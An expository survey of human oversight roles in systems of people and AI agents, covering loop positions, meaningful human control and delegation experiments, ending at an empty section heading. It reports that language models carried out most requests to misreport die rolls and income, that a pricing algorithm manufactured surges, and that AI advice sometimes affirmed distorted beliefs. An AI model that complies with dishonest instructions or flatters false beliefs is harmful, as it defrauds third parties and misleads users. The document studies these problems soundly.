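# Human roles and human agency in systems of people and AI agents

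## Positions in a decision chain and what agency means

A decision chain is the sequence of people and software that turns a goal into an action. Some people in the chain set the goals, some approve or stop what software proposes, and some carry out instructions that software issues. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about how much a person in each position can know, change and be held responsible for. The argument has taken new forms with the spread of AI agents, which are software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools.

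A bank loan application passes through an ordinary decision chain. Software collects the applicant's account history and credit register entries, a statistical model computes a score from them, and a rule turns any score below a threshold into a proposed refusal. A clerk sees the proposal and either confirms it or departs from it (an override). The bank then sends the applicant a letter with the decision. If she complains, an appeals officer reopens the file and may reverse the result.

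The bank is the principal, the organisation that has delegated its goal (to lend money that gets repaid) to the people and software further down the chain. The clerk is an overseer insofar as her job is to check, stop or reverse what the software does. The bank's rules determine who has decision authority, the recognised power to settle what happens, but that person may not have the practical ability to settle it. For example, the software may not let a clerk approve a loan even though she has full authority to lend. A technician with access to the database can also change an outcome without having the authority to do so. If an AI agent replaced the scoring model, it would add steps that nobody had listed beforehand. It might query another register, write to the applicant for a missing payslip and draft the letter itself.

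### Levels and stages of automation

The oldest way to describe such a chain is by how much of it the machine does. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step scale in 1978, in a report on undersea teleoperators, the vehicles and mechanical arms that people work from a distance. In the later wording that researchers usually cite, the scale runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help.
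2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
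10. The computer acts and takes no account of the person.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added a second dimension by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and letting the level of automation differ between stages. The loan example shows why one number per system is not enough. Software may gather the account data and compute the score with no person involved, which puts the first two stages near the top of the scale, but then wait for the clerk to decide. Saying that the bank has automated its lending doesn't distinguish this chain from one with no clerk.

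The 1978 scale orders arrangements by degree, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this hides a difference in kind between the adjacent levels 5 and 6. At level 5, nothing comes out until the person acts, whereas at level 6 the process runs by itself and she can intervene to change its course. If the loan clerk is ill and nobody replaces her, no refusals go out that day at level 5, but at level 6 they all do, including those she would have stopped.

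### In, on, over, along and under the loop

The gate and the switch correspond to the two best-known phrases in the field, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A system waits for a human in the loop before it acts, while a human on the loop can intervene in a system that otherwise proceeds. Singh and Szajnfarber (2023) illustrate the difference with the Patriot missile-defence system, where the same operator can be in either position depending on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it proceeds unless the operator overrides it.

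Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *Preposition Salad* that academia, government and industry use the loop terms so inconsistently that it is unclear what sort of oversight anyone intends. To fix this, they propose a decision tree in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) that starts with whose action is strictly necessary to complete the loop. If both the person's and the software's actions are necessary, the person is in the loop, in one of several roles. An approver accepts or rejects a single plan, a selector chooses among several plans, and a member of a human-AI team divides the work with the software.

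Where the software's action alone would complete the loop, the person's position depends on whether she acts on her own initiative or at the software's prompting, and whether her access to the controls is direct or indirect. The clerk who can stop a refusal before the evening's mailing is on the loop because she acts directly and on her own initiative. The bank's credit director is over the loop because he sets goals and limits in advance. He sets the threshold, tells the system to lend cautiously or boldly, and reads the quarterly figures, but he doesn't handle individual files.

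A person along the loop helps when the software calls on her, like a bank clerk who is sent only the borderline files. Singh and Szajnfarber give no worked example of a person under the loop, but the position's place beside "along" in their tree suggests someone who assists when the software prompts her and has only indirect access to the controls. A clerk who chases a missing payslip because a file has turned red on her screen would fit. The other half of the tree reverses the roles, so that the person does the work and the software is on, over, along or under the loop, as when emergency braking takes control of a car from its driver.

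Singh and Szajnfarber used a simulated minefield to test whether position in the decision chain matters when the software stays the same. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI system classifies the road as clear or not clear, and one or the other chooses the route for a ground vehicle. The simulated AI was faster than the simulated human but more erratic across terrains. They varied the arrangement of human and AI roles, along with the size and terrain of the map. Arrangement, environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. The results of the mixed systems did not consistently fall between the human-only and AI-only results, as an average of the two would. However, the simulated humans followed a few simple rules. The simulated approver, for example, trusted the AI a little more after each correct call and less after hitting a mine. The result therefore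 supports the claim that position matters in itself, but it doesn't show what tired or distracted people would do in the same positions.

Being over the loop has attracted the most new work, because AI agents make the other positions harder to maintain. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research-group lead whose AI agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each action would be a worse version of her old job, but if she only read a weekly summary, she would learn of a leaked manuscript after the leak. They propose that she write down rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, let the AI agent work, and then revise the rules after inspecting what happened. Their proposal follows the outline of Sheridan's account of the supervisor, who plans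 the task, teaches the computer, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the run. Automation makes monitoring harder and shifts the supervisor's main work to planning beforehand and learning afterwards.

Baum and Laux count that scheme as oversight only if someone can revise the constraints while the system is in service. Otherwise, they treat a constraint as an ordinary design choice, and the person who made it no longer oversees anything. They also distinguish this anticipatory control from review after the event. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. This feedback can improve later answers but can't change the ones students have already read.

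Other writers define these terms differently. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, follow a distinction that Natarajan and colleagues drew in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024). They would call a doctor who consults a diagnostic program and then decides part of an AI-in-the-loop system, because she keeps the final authority. They reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI component drives the decisions and people are involved only selectively. Used this way, the phrase implies that the person does not have the last word, which is nearly the opposite of what a bank means when it assures customers that there is a human in the loop. Writing on coding tools keeps the older distinction. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a person is in the loop when she approves every consequential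 action before it runs, and on the loop when she watches alerts and steps in for exceptions.

Even among people who are plainly in the loop, the contribution varies a great deal. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow from computability theory to say how. One arrangement resembles a many-one reduction, in which the machine boils a case down to a single question and the answer to that question is the output. The clerk with a confirm key works this way. Another resembles a Turing reduction, in which the machine may put any number of questions at any point and use each answer in what it does next. A person whose monitoring is trivial adds nothing at all to the computation, which would finish for every input without her. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the legal status and the safety of these arrangements differ greatly, though all three travel under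 one name. (The legal tests of human involvement have a vocabulary of their own.)

### Assistant, arbiter and manager

The loop positions describe a person's relation to a machine but not to customers or bosses. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers: six in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management jobs or jobs under automated scheduling. The researchers sorted the systems these workers used by who made the decision and who had to account for it.

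In healthcare, the AI system was an assistant. It flagged an anomaly in a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the clinician decided. "We make the final call," one radiologist said. In finance, it was an arbiter. Underwriting software issued approvals and denials, and bankers explained them to customers. In the third group, it was a manager. Lee and colleagues use this word for a structural position in which the software's output had become the default that everyone organized their work around, sometimes because of a formal rule and sometimes only because colleagues expected it.

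The loop vocabulary fits the bankers' position worst. A banker who passes on a refusal may be neither a gate nor a switch, but the customer still shouts at her. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved to a system. This changes what a worker needs from an explanation. The radiologist wants one so that she can check the finding, while the banker wants one she can repeat to a customer, preferably with an alternative to offer.

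Sixteen interviews can show that these configurations exist, but not how common they are. Each role also coincided with one line of work, so the interviews cannot show whether the bankers' troubles came from the arbiter role or from banking. A hospital where software issued binding triage decisions would be a better test. If Lee and colleagues are right, its nurses should report troubles similar to the bankers'.

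### Four things called agency

Lee and colleagues distinguish agency from authority and accountability, and say that a software system has agency to the extent that its outputs suggest, decide or direct. When people ask whether a *person* still has agency in a decision chain, they may be asking whether she causes the outcome, acts for her own reasons, has the authority to decide, or is answerable for what happened. A loan officer who reads the file, makes up her mind, signs the letter and hears the complaint meets all four descriptions, which is perhaps why people ordinarily use one word for them. With software in the chain, her job could keep any one of the four without the others.

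The first case is a bank clerk who must press a key before each refusal goes out but is not allowed to change any. She causes the outcome in a strict sense, since no letter is sent without her keystroke. Baum and Laux would count her as a human in the loop, however routine the sign-off. But her own reasons make no difference to the outcome, she has no authority, and the bank's complaints department explains the refusals.

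In another version of the case, she has time to study the file. She notices that the applicant's income is seasonal and that the model has treated the quiet months as unemployment, so she writes a memo in favour of the loan. She would have written the opposite if the payslips had looked different. This comes close to the standard of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, philosophers of moral responsibility whose theory Liu and Xu (2025) summarise in *Human-controllable AI*. On that theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if she acts through a process that responds to reasons and is her own. The memo meets both conditions, but nobody reads it and the refusal goes out on schedule.

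The second demand is harder to meet than it looks, because software can become part of the reasons themselves. Baum and Laux distinguish cases in which person and system form their judgments separately from "hybrid" ones, in which the person's judgment could not have had the same content without the system. Their example is a surgeon who operates with an image of the organs overlaid on her view. A clerk who reads the score before the file may be closer to the hybrid case than she thinks.

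People in offices often have authority without the rest. Suppose the bank's handbook gives a second clerk the power to override any refusal, but she has four hundred files a day and opens none of them. The outcomes would be the same if her post were vacant, and head office takes the complaints. Her power is still real in a way that the first clerk's keystroke is not, because the applicant would get the money if she did override a refusal.

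The fourth clerk is Lee and colleagues' banker. She had no part in refusing the loan and could not have granted it, though perhaps she would have if she could. She still has to justify the refusal to the applicant.

Whether this kind of answerability is fair depends on what the person could have done beforehand. Baum and colleagues defend a strict form of it, in which a principal who sets an AI agent to work owes an account of the harm it does even if she was not at fault. They argue that she owes this account because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The research-group lead had such an opportunity, since she could have forbidden her AI agent to attach unpublished manuscripts, but the banker did not. If the bank and its customers *blame* the banker for the refusal, she becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the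 blame for a system over which she had little control.

In psychology, "agency" sometimes refers to a fifth thing, the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing an event by one's own action. This feeling can differ from what the person actually caused. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had a meaningful choice, and they also felt that they knew less. The clerk at the confirm key may likewise feel that the refusals have nothing to do with her. Her key press does help cause them, even though she has no meaningful choice about them.

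### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

None of the four senses settles whether people control the chain as a whole. That kind of control is usually called meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Liu and Xu. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it with two conditions, building on Fischer and Ravizza's theory.

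The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to vary systematically with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. A system can meet the tracking condition with no person in or on the loop, and it can fail to meet it even if a person has to approve every step.

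A scoring system could meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose contractors built it in pieces, each of them knowing only one component, and the bank operates it through a panel of policy settings. When the bank decides to stop counting parental leave against applicants, an employee changes a setting and the scores change correctly. When an applicant's debts fall, her score rises. The system tracks the bank's reasons for lending and refusing, but nobody at the bank and none of the contractors understands what the whole system can and cannot do. If it began to refuse widows, nobody would have been in a position to foresee it.

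The definition of tracking leaves open which reasons a system should respond to, and whose. On the first question, Baum and colleagues report that Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons by their distance from the action. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to near reasons, such as the need to brake for a pedestrian, and still fail to respond to a distant one, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than fast. The loan system might likewise respond to each payslip but not to the bank's promise to keep lending in poor districts. The question of whose reasons count is harder to settle, because the bank, the applicant and the regulator have different ones. A system that tracked only the bank's reasons would be under somebody's meaningful control, but the applicant would not find that control meaningful. Liu and Xu concede that meaningful human control still has no universally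 accepted definition.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

People can control a decision chain as a whole even if an overseer within it is useless. If one engineer at the bank understood the scoring system thoroughly, tracing would succeed because of her, even if the clerk could neither understand nor change what was on the screen. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most usable test for an individual overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

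An overseer needs causal power, the power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options" as causal power. These are controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an action that the workplace disregards by default. A clerk's memo is also a pseudo-option if nobody reads it.

She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow if she did. She does not need perfect knowledge. A clerk who cannot explain the model's arithmetic but knows that it misreads seasonal income knows enough for the seasonal worker's file.

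The clerk needs self-control, meaning that she can settle on a course of action and carry it through. Drunkenness and lack of sleep can undermine it, and so can inattention. Sterz and colleagues count it as a failure of self-control when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests for permission, is also a failure of self-control, and a bank can cause it just by sending its clerk enough files.

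Last, the overseer needs fitting intentions: she must want to reduce the risks her post exists to reduce, with due regard for everyone else's interests. A racist who overrides an admissions system to keep out applicants of colour has power, knowledge and self-control, but his oversight is worthless. A more common problem is a conflict of duties. For example, a clerk whose bonus depends on the number of files closed has a reason to let refusals stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs, accepts that designers cannot keep out people with bad intentions, but argues that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

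According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They summarize their theory as "effectiveness equals moral responsibility plus fitting intentions". On this account, if the fourth clerk lacked the power to change the refusal, she was not morally responsible for it, regardless of what the customer believes or what is written in the bank's handbook, and so she was not overseeing anything either.

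The definition has two limits. It is deliberately vague, since knowledge that is sufficient for deciding on a loan is not sufficient for overseeing a surgical robot, effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues decline to say how much is enough. It is also tied to risk, and an employer who wants a person in the chain for speed or accuracy, or to have someone to sue, might accept much less. Still, the four conditions can be applied to any overseer, whether in a bank, a hospital or a test car, and bad cases clearly fail them. For example, the clerk with four hundred files a day has causal power but no epistemic access.

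The conditions also cover two well-known hazards of working with automatic systems. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In the usual definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, the output serves as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The clerk sees a low score and stops reading, so she misses the payslips at the back of the file that would have changed her mind. Her epistemic access shrinks even though nobody has taken any information away from her. Automation bias is most likely with systems that usually work, because it is then reasonable to direct attention elsewhere.

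The other, older hazard lies in the job that automation leaves to people. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, described it in 1983 as the irony of automation. Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, but they leave people the parts they could not automate, usually the rare and difficult cases, along with the duty to watch the machine. The operator then faces the hardest cases without having practiced on the easy ones. Sterz and colleagues note a similar problem in AI systems meant to outdo human experts, where the experts whose flaws the system was supposed to overcome become its overseers. As the bank's scoring model improves, the clerk judges fewer files herself and so has less practice when the model gets one wrong.

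## Setting the goal in the die-roll delegation experiments

The bank's credit director states a goal, and other people and software carry it out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what principals in this position ask for when a dishonest result would pay them. The experiments are based on two games in which lying earns money.

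### Rules, examples and a dial

In the first game, a participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. For each roll, she earned the reported number in cents, whatever the die showed, so reporting a 1 as a 6 earned her an extra five cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. The most anyone could earn was 60 cents. The stakes were tiny, but behaviour in this game predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

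In the first study, 597 Americans took part in one of four randomly assigned conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it differently:

- With explicit rules, the participant filled in what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With training data, she chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One was honest, one contained some inflated reports, and in the third every report was a six.
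- With a goal, she set a seven-notch dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study with 801 participants repeated the design but let people in the last three groups report for themselves instead of delegating. About half of them delegated, and the table counts only those who did.

| Condition | Participants, first study | Participants, second study | Honest, both studies |
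|---|---|---|---|
| Own reports | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Explicit rules | 142 | 104 | about 75% |
| Training data | 150 | 103 | about 50% |
| Goal on a dial | 153 | 99 | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected the low figures for training data and goals, but not the drop from 95% to 75% under explicit rules. A rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" spells out the lie completely, yet five times as many people wrote such rules as lied in their own reports, so vagueness can't explain that part of the effect. It may be because participants write their rules once, in the abstract, and never have to type a false number while the true one is on the screen.

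Most of the 85% of participants who "cheated" when setting a goal asked for something milder than ten sixes. A participant counted as honest only if she chose the "maximize accuracy" end of the dial, so a single notch towards profit, worth about four cents if the notches were evenly spaced, made her a partial cheat. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press statement on the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, between a third and a half of the cheats in this condition chose maximum profit. The main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported totals instead of the categories, and when they relabelled the dial, so the effect is not an artefact of the cut-off.

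### Whether a vague goal lessens agency or hides it

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to lie. People pass up dishonest gains partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest or be seen that way by others. This reluctance still affects a principal who writes rules, because she has to state the lie. With a dial, she only indicates that she would like more profit and the program works out which reports to falsify, so she can collect 60 cents without having told anyone to misreport a roll.

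People did this with human delegates long before they could instruct software. A 2022 paper, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could let someone else decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose the delegates who would give the least, and donations fell.

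But delegation can also make people behave better. Handing decisions to artificial agents made the paper's own participants more cooperative in a game about a shared risk.

Participants with a dial may only have appeared to have less agency than those who wrote rules. The program started from the ten true rolls and changed randomly selected ones until they added up to the total for that dial setting, between 35 and 60. The participant therefore chose her exact payout, and the program randomly selected only which rolls to falsify. At the top setting, there was nothing left to select, because ten rolls add up to 60 only if every one is a six, so turning the dial to "maximize profit" had the same result as writing "report 6" six times.

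The principal could hardly plead ignorance either, because the game offers no honest way to earn more, and anyone who understood the payments could work out what a goal of profit would involve. She had power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts and control of herself, which is enough to make her morally responsible on Sterz and colleagues' account. The vague goal in this experiment made her agency harder to see but barely reduced it.

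Instructions in ordinary language show the same kind of concealment. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions to a delegate and afterwards said which reports they had intended. By their own account, 10% had wanted partial cheating, but outside readers of the instructions put the figure at 25%. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the delegate to do what it thought right and then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

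However, free-text instructions can be as vague as the writer likes, and they led to far less cheating than the dial. Only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any dishonesty by the writers' own account, and 40% did according to outside readers. The dial itself may have encouraged cheating, since a setting labelled "maximize profit" can look like something the researchers consider acceptable.

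Outside the laboratory, a vague goal can reduce what the principal knows. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing algorithm, tasked with maximizing profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing. A manager who set that goal might honestly have expected better routes and shorter waits. Because she did not foresee the scheme, she would have had less control over it than the die-roll participant had over her ten sixes. But she would still have chosen to set a goal without limits, and Baum and colleagues would hold her answerable for that earlier choice. Her ignorance would also be harder to excuse once drivers started complaining.

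It remains unclear whether the die-roll participants believed their own excuse. Köbis and colleagues asked them about guilt and responsibility but could not clearly interpret the answers. A variation on the experiment could help by showing each participant the falsified reports and having her confirm them before she is paid. If many people then turned the dial back towards accuracy, the vague goal had been helping them avoid seeing the lie. If they confirmed the reports, it had mainly given them an excuse to offer others.

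### Requests to cheat and the delegates who received them

To compare how human and AI delegates respond to dishonest instructions, Köbis and colleagues had the 390 principals write one instruction for a human and one for an AI system. They then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human delegates earned five cents for every report that matched what the principal had intended, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

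The principals did not ask the machine for significantly more cheating than they asked of people. However, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that human delegates carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. Both carried out honest instructions more than 96% of the time.

The second game gave similar results with a more familiar kind of lie. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. Human delegates obeyed 26% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 obeyed 61%. The 695 principals in this game did want slightly more cheating from AI delegates than from human ones. On average, they wanted an AI delegate to declare 82.9% of their income and a human delegate to declare 85.0%.

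A human delegate who can refuse instructions is in effect an unappointed overseer. Software that replaces the delegate carries out the principal's wishes more reliably, which gives the principal more causal power over the outcome. So it is odd to say that a principal who delegates to a machine has given up agency, even if she may feel further from the result.

Companies can try to build the refusal into the software. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings on four language models, placing each either in the system's background instructions or at the end of the principal's message. Without a warning, three of the models complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll game, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect except on GPT-4, the oldest of the four. The most effective warning forbade the model to misreport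 die rolls under any circumstances, and it worked best at the end of the principal's message. A principal who wants to cheat has no reason to put it there, so someone else would have to impose it, much as an organisation can write limits in advance for a coding agent.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may refuse more or less often. The results for principals depend less on the model, since the machine in the first two studies was a simple program. After trying all the arrangements, 74% of participants in each game said they would rather do the task themselves next time, which suggests that people are not eager to hand over such tasks.

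### Bargaining through an AI agent

The principals in the die-roll experiments profited from the gap between setting a goal and carrying it out, but when an AI agent has to bargain, the same gap can cost an honest principal money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran in December 2025 with 69 of its employees. Each had $100 to spend and some belongings to sell.

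Claude interviewed every employee for less than ten minutes. The employees said what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices, and could add instructions on style. One wanted to come across as nice because the buyers were his coworkers, another told his AI agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and a third asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy. Anthropic turned the answers into standing instructions. The AI agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The employees were over the loop at the start, but Baum and Laux would not call this oversight because the employees could not revise their instructions once trading began.

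Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The employees did not know about this difference. One of the all-Opus versions was binding, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

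In the mixed markets, employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that users of less capable AI agents lose significant sums to users of stronger ones.

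The tone of the instructions made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Imas, Lee and Misra reached a different conclusion in *Agentic Interactions*, where people wrote the instructions for their AI buyers and sellers themselves. In that market, who wrote the instructions affected the results as much as shared information or code did, and often more. The abstract, reprinted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the relevant skill "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue one's own objectives.

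The two findings may be compatible. Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal, which probably evened out differences in how well people write instructions. The employees also had only one attempt, while participants in the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) refined their instructions repeatedly over some 120,000 negotiations.

The employees with Haiku apparently didn't notice that they had done worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06, and employees with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Before revealing which market was binding, Anthropic asked people to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance.

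This is weaker evidence of blindness than it first seems. With only 28 people, a modest preference for Opus would be hard to detect. The four results also contained different goods, so an employee might reasonably prefer the market in which she overpaid for a bike to the one in which she got a bargain on a plush toy. But a principal outside an experiment would know even less, because she would see one result and have nothing to compare it with. She would have set the goal and authorised the purchase without being able to tell whether her AI agent had served her well.

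Short instructions also left gaps unrelated to the model's strength. One employee's AI agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. He could have prevented this by mentioning the snowboard or by reviewing the purchase before it went through, but the snowboard had not come up in the interview and the design did not let him approve purchases. An AI system could instead advise or coach a person who does her own bargaining. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) criticises earlier studies for leaving out how much control the user keeps.

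If differences between AI agents persist, richer principals could buy agents that bargain better. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that would let an AI agent deal only with others of similar ability. It leaves open whether this inequality would be worse than the kinds that already exist, and points out that AI agents could also help people against powerful online platforms.

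### Handing over the aim

The employees in Project Deal knew roughly what they wanted, but other people ask an AI system to decide that for them, for instance by asking whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

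A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for each problem. Reality distortion potential arises when the AI system confirms a user's doubtful beliefs, such as that the government is watching him. Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user lets the system decide what is right or wrong. Action distortion potential arises when a user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the system.

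One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Software then grouped descriptions of the conversations and summarised the groups, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was severe reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but above one in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

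Many of the cases about actions involved complete scripts. Some users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, received the exact words and advice on when to send them, and came back for the next line. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. They found no such signs for value judgments. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude.

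The rates are also rough for other reasons. The ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale one step can separate "moderate" from "severe". The study covers one company's product, and Sharma and McCain worked for that company. It also analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track a user who asks for guidance every day for a year. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

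An obvious reply is that accepting good advice can be an exercise of agency. A patient who takes the medicine her doctor recommends chose whom to ask, wants to get well, and would probably object if he prescribed something absurd. Someone who asks Claude to word a difficult letter may also know what she wants the letter to achieve. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, what matters is whether a decision responds to reasons and is the person's own, and a decision to follow advice can meet both conditions.

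Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They say that deference is neither disempowering in itself nor necessarily a problem, and they use the doctor as an example of potential that may never turn into harm. But their rating scale counts a user as a severe case if she outsources many decisions across different areas, whether the advice was good or bad. The reply is therefore a good argument against reading the rates as a count of people who lost control. Users rarely pushed back, but that doesn't show whether they had lost control, because people have little reason to push back against good advice.

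The reply is weaker when the user has delegated the choice of goal. A woman who wants to end a relationship kindly can read a draft message and see that it is cruel. If she instead asks whether to end it and has no view of her own, she has much less to test the answer against. She can still exercise agency by choosing an adviser with good judgment, but she needs some way to tell whether an adviser's judgment is good.

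Her own satisfaction is a poor guide to that. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but fell well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, presumably because many of them had come to regret what they did.

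## Overriding a risk score in Allegheny County's child-protection screening

Since August 2016, workers who answer the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a software-generated risk score for most of the reports they handle. They can check the score against the case file and the caller's account. They can recommend against it, and their supervisors can override it.

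### From the call to the investigation

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, records about 15,000 hotline calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. Most of the others allege neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. An investigation burdens the family, but a child can die if the county wrongly dismisses a report.

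A call worker takes down the allegation and searches the county's data warehouse for records on the people involved, such as earlier reports, arrests, jail stays and other contacts with public services. She recommends either investigating the report ("screening in") or not ("screening out"). Then she runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that condenses hundreds of these records into a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor reads the report and the score and decides whether to screen the report in. If the supervisor does, an investigator from a regional office, who doesn't see the score, visits the home. The investigator may close the matter or open a case for services, and in severe cases a court orders the child's removal.

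In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still screen it out if she documented her reasons. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe the later rules in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. The default is to investigate if the score is above 17 and the family has a child of 16 or younger. The tool recommends screening out the report if the score is below 11 and the family has no child under 12. In both cases, the tool displays the recommendation but hides the score.

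*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a web page of the county's Department of Human Services, now describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The model predicts something narrower. The first version combined two estimates: the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. The screen showed the highest figure for any child in the report. Later versions predict only removal. Removal depends on investigators and judges as well as parents, and a child can be badly hurt without being removed.

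The model also works from past records, while the worker has just heard what happened this week. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) quotes a caseworker who said that the score ignores the allegation "even if it says, 'Dad killed Mom in front of the kids.'" Another caseworker described a family whom the county had just investigated and found to be doing fine. When an anonymous caller repeated the complaint, the score was high again.

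### Wrong scores on the screen

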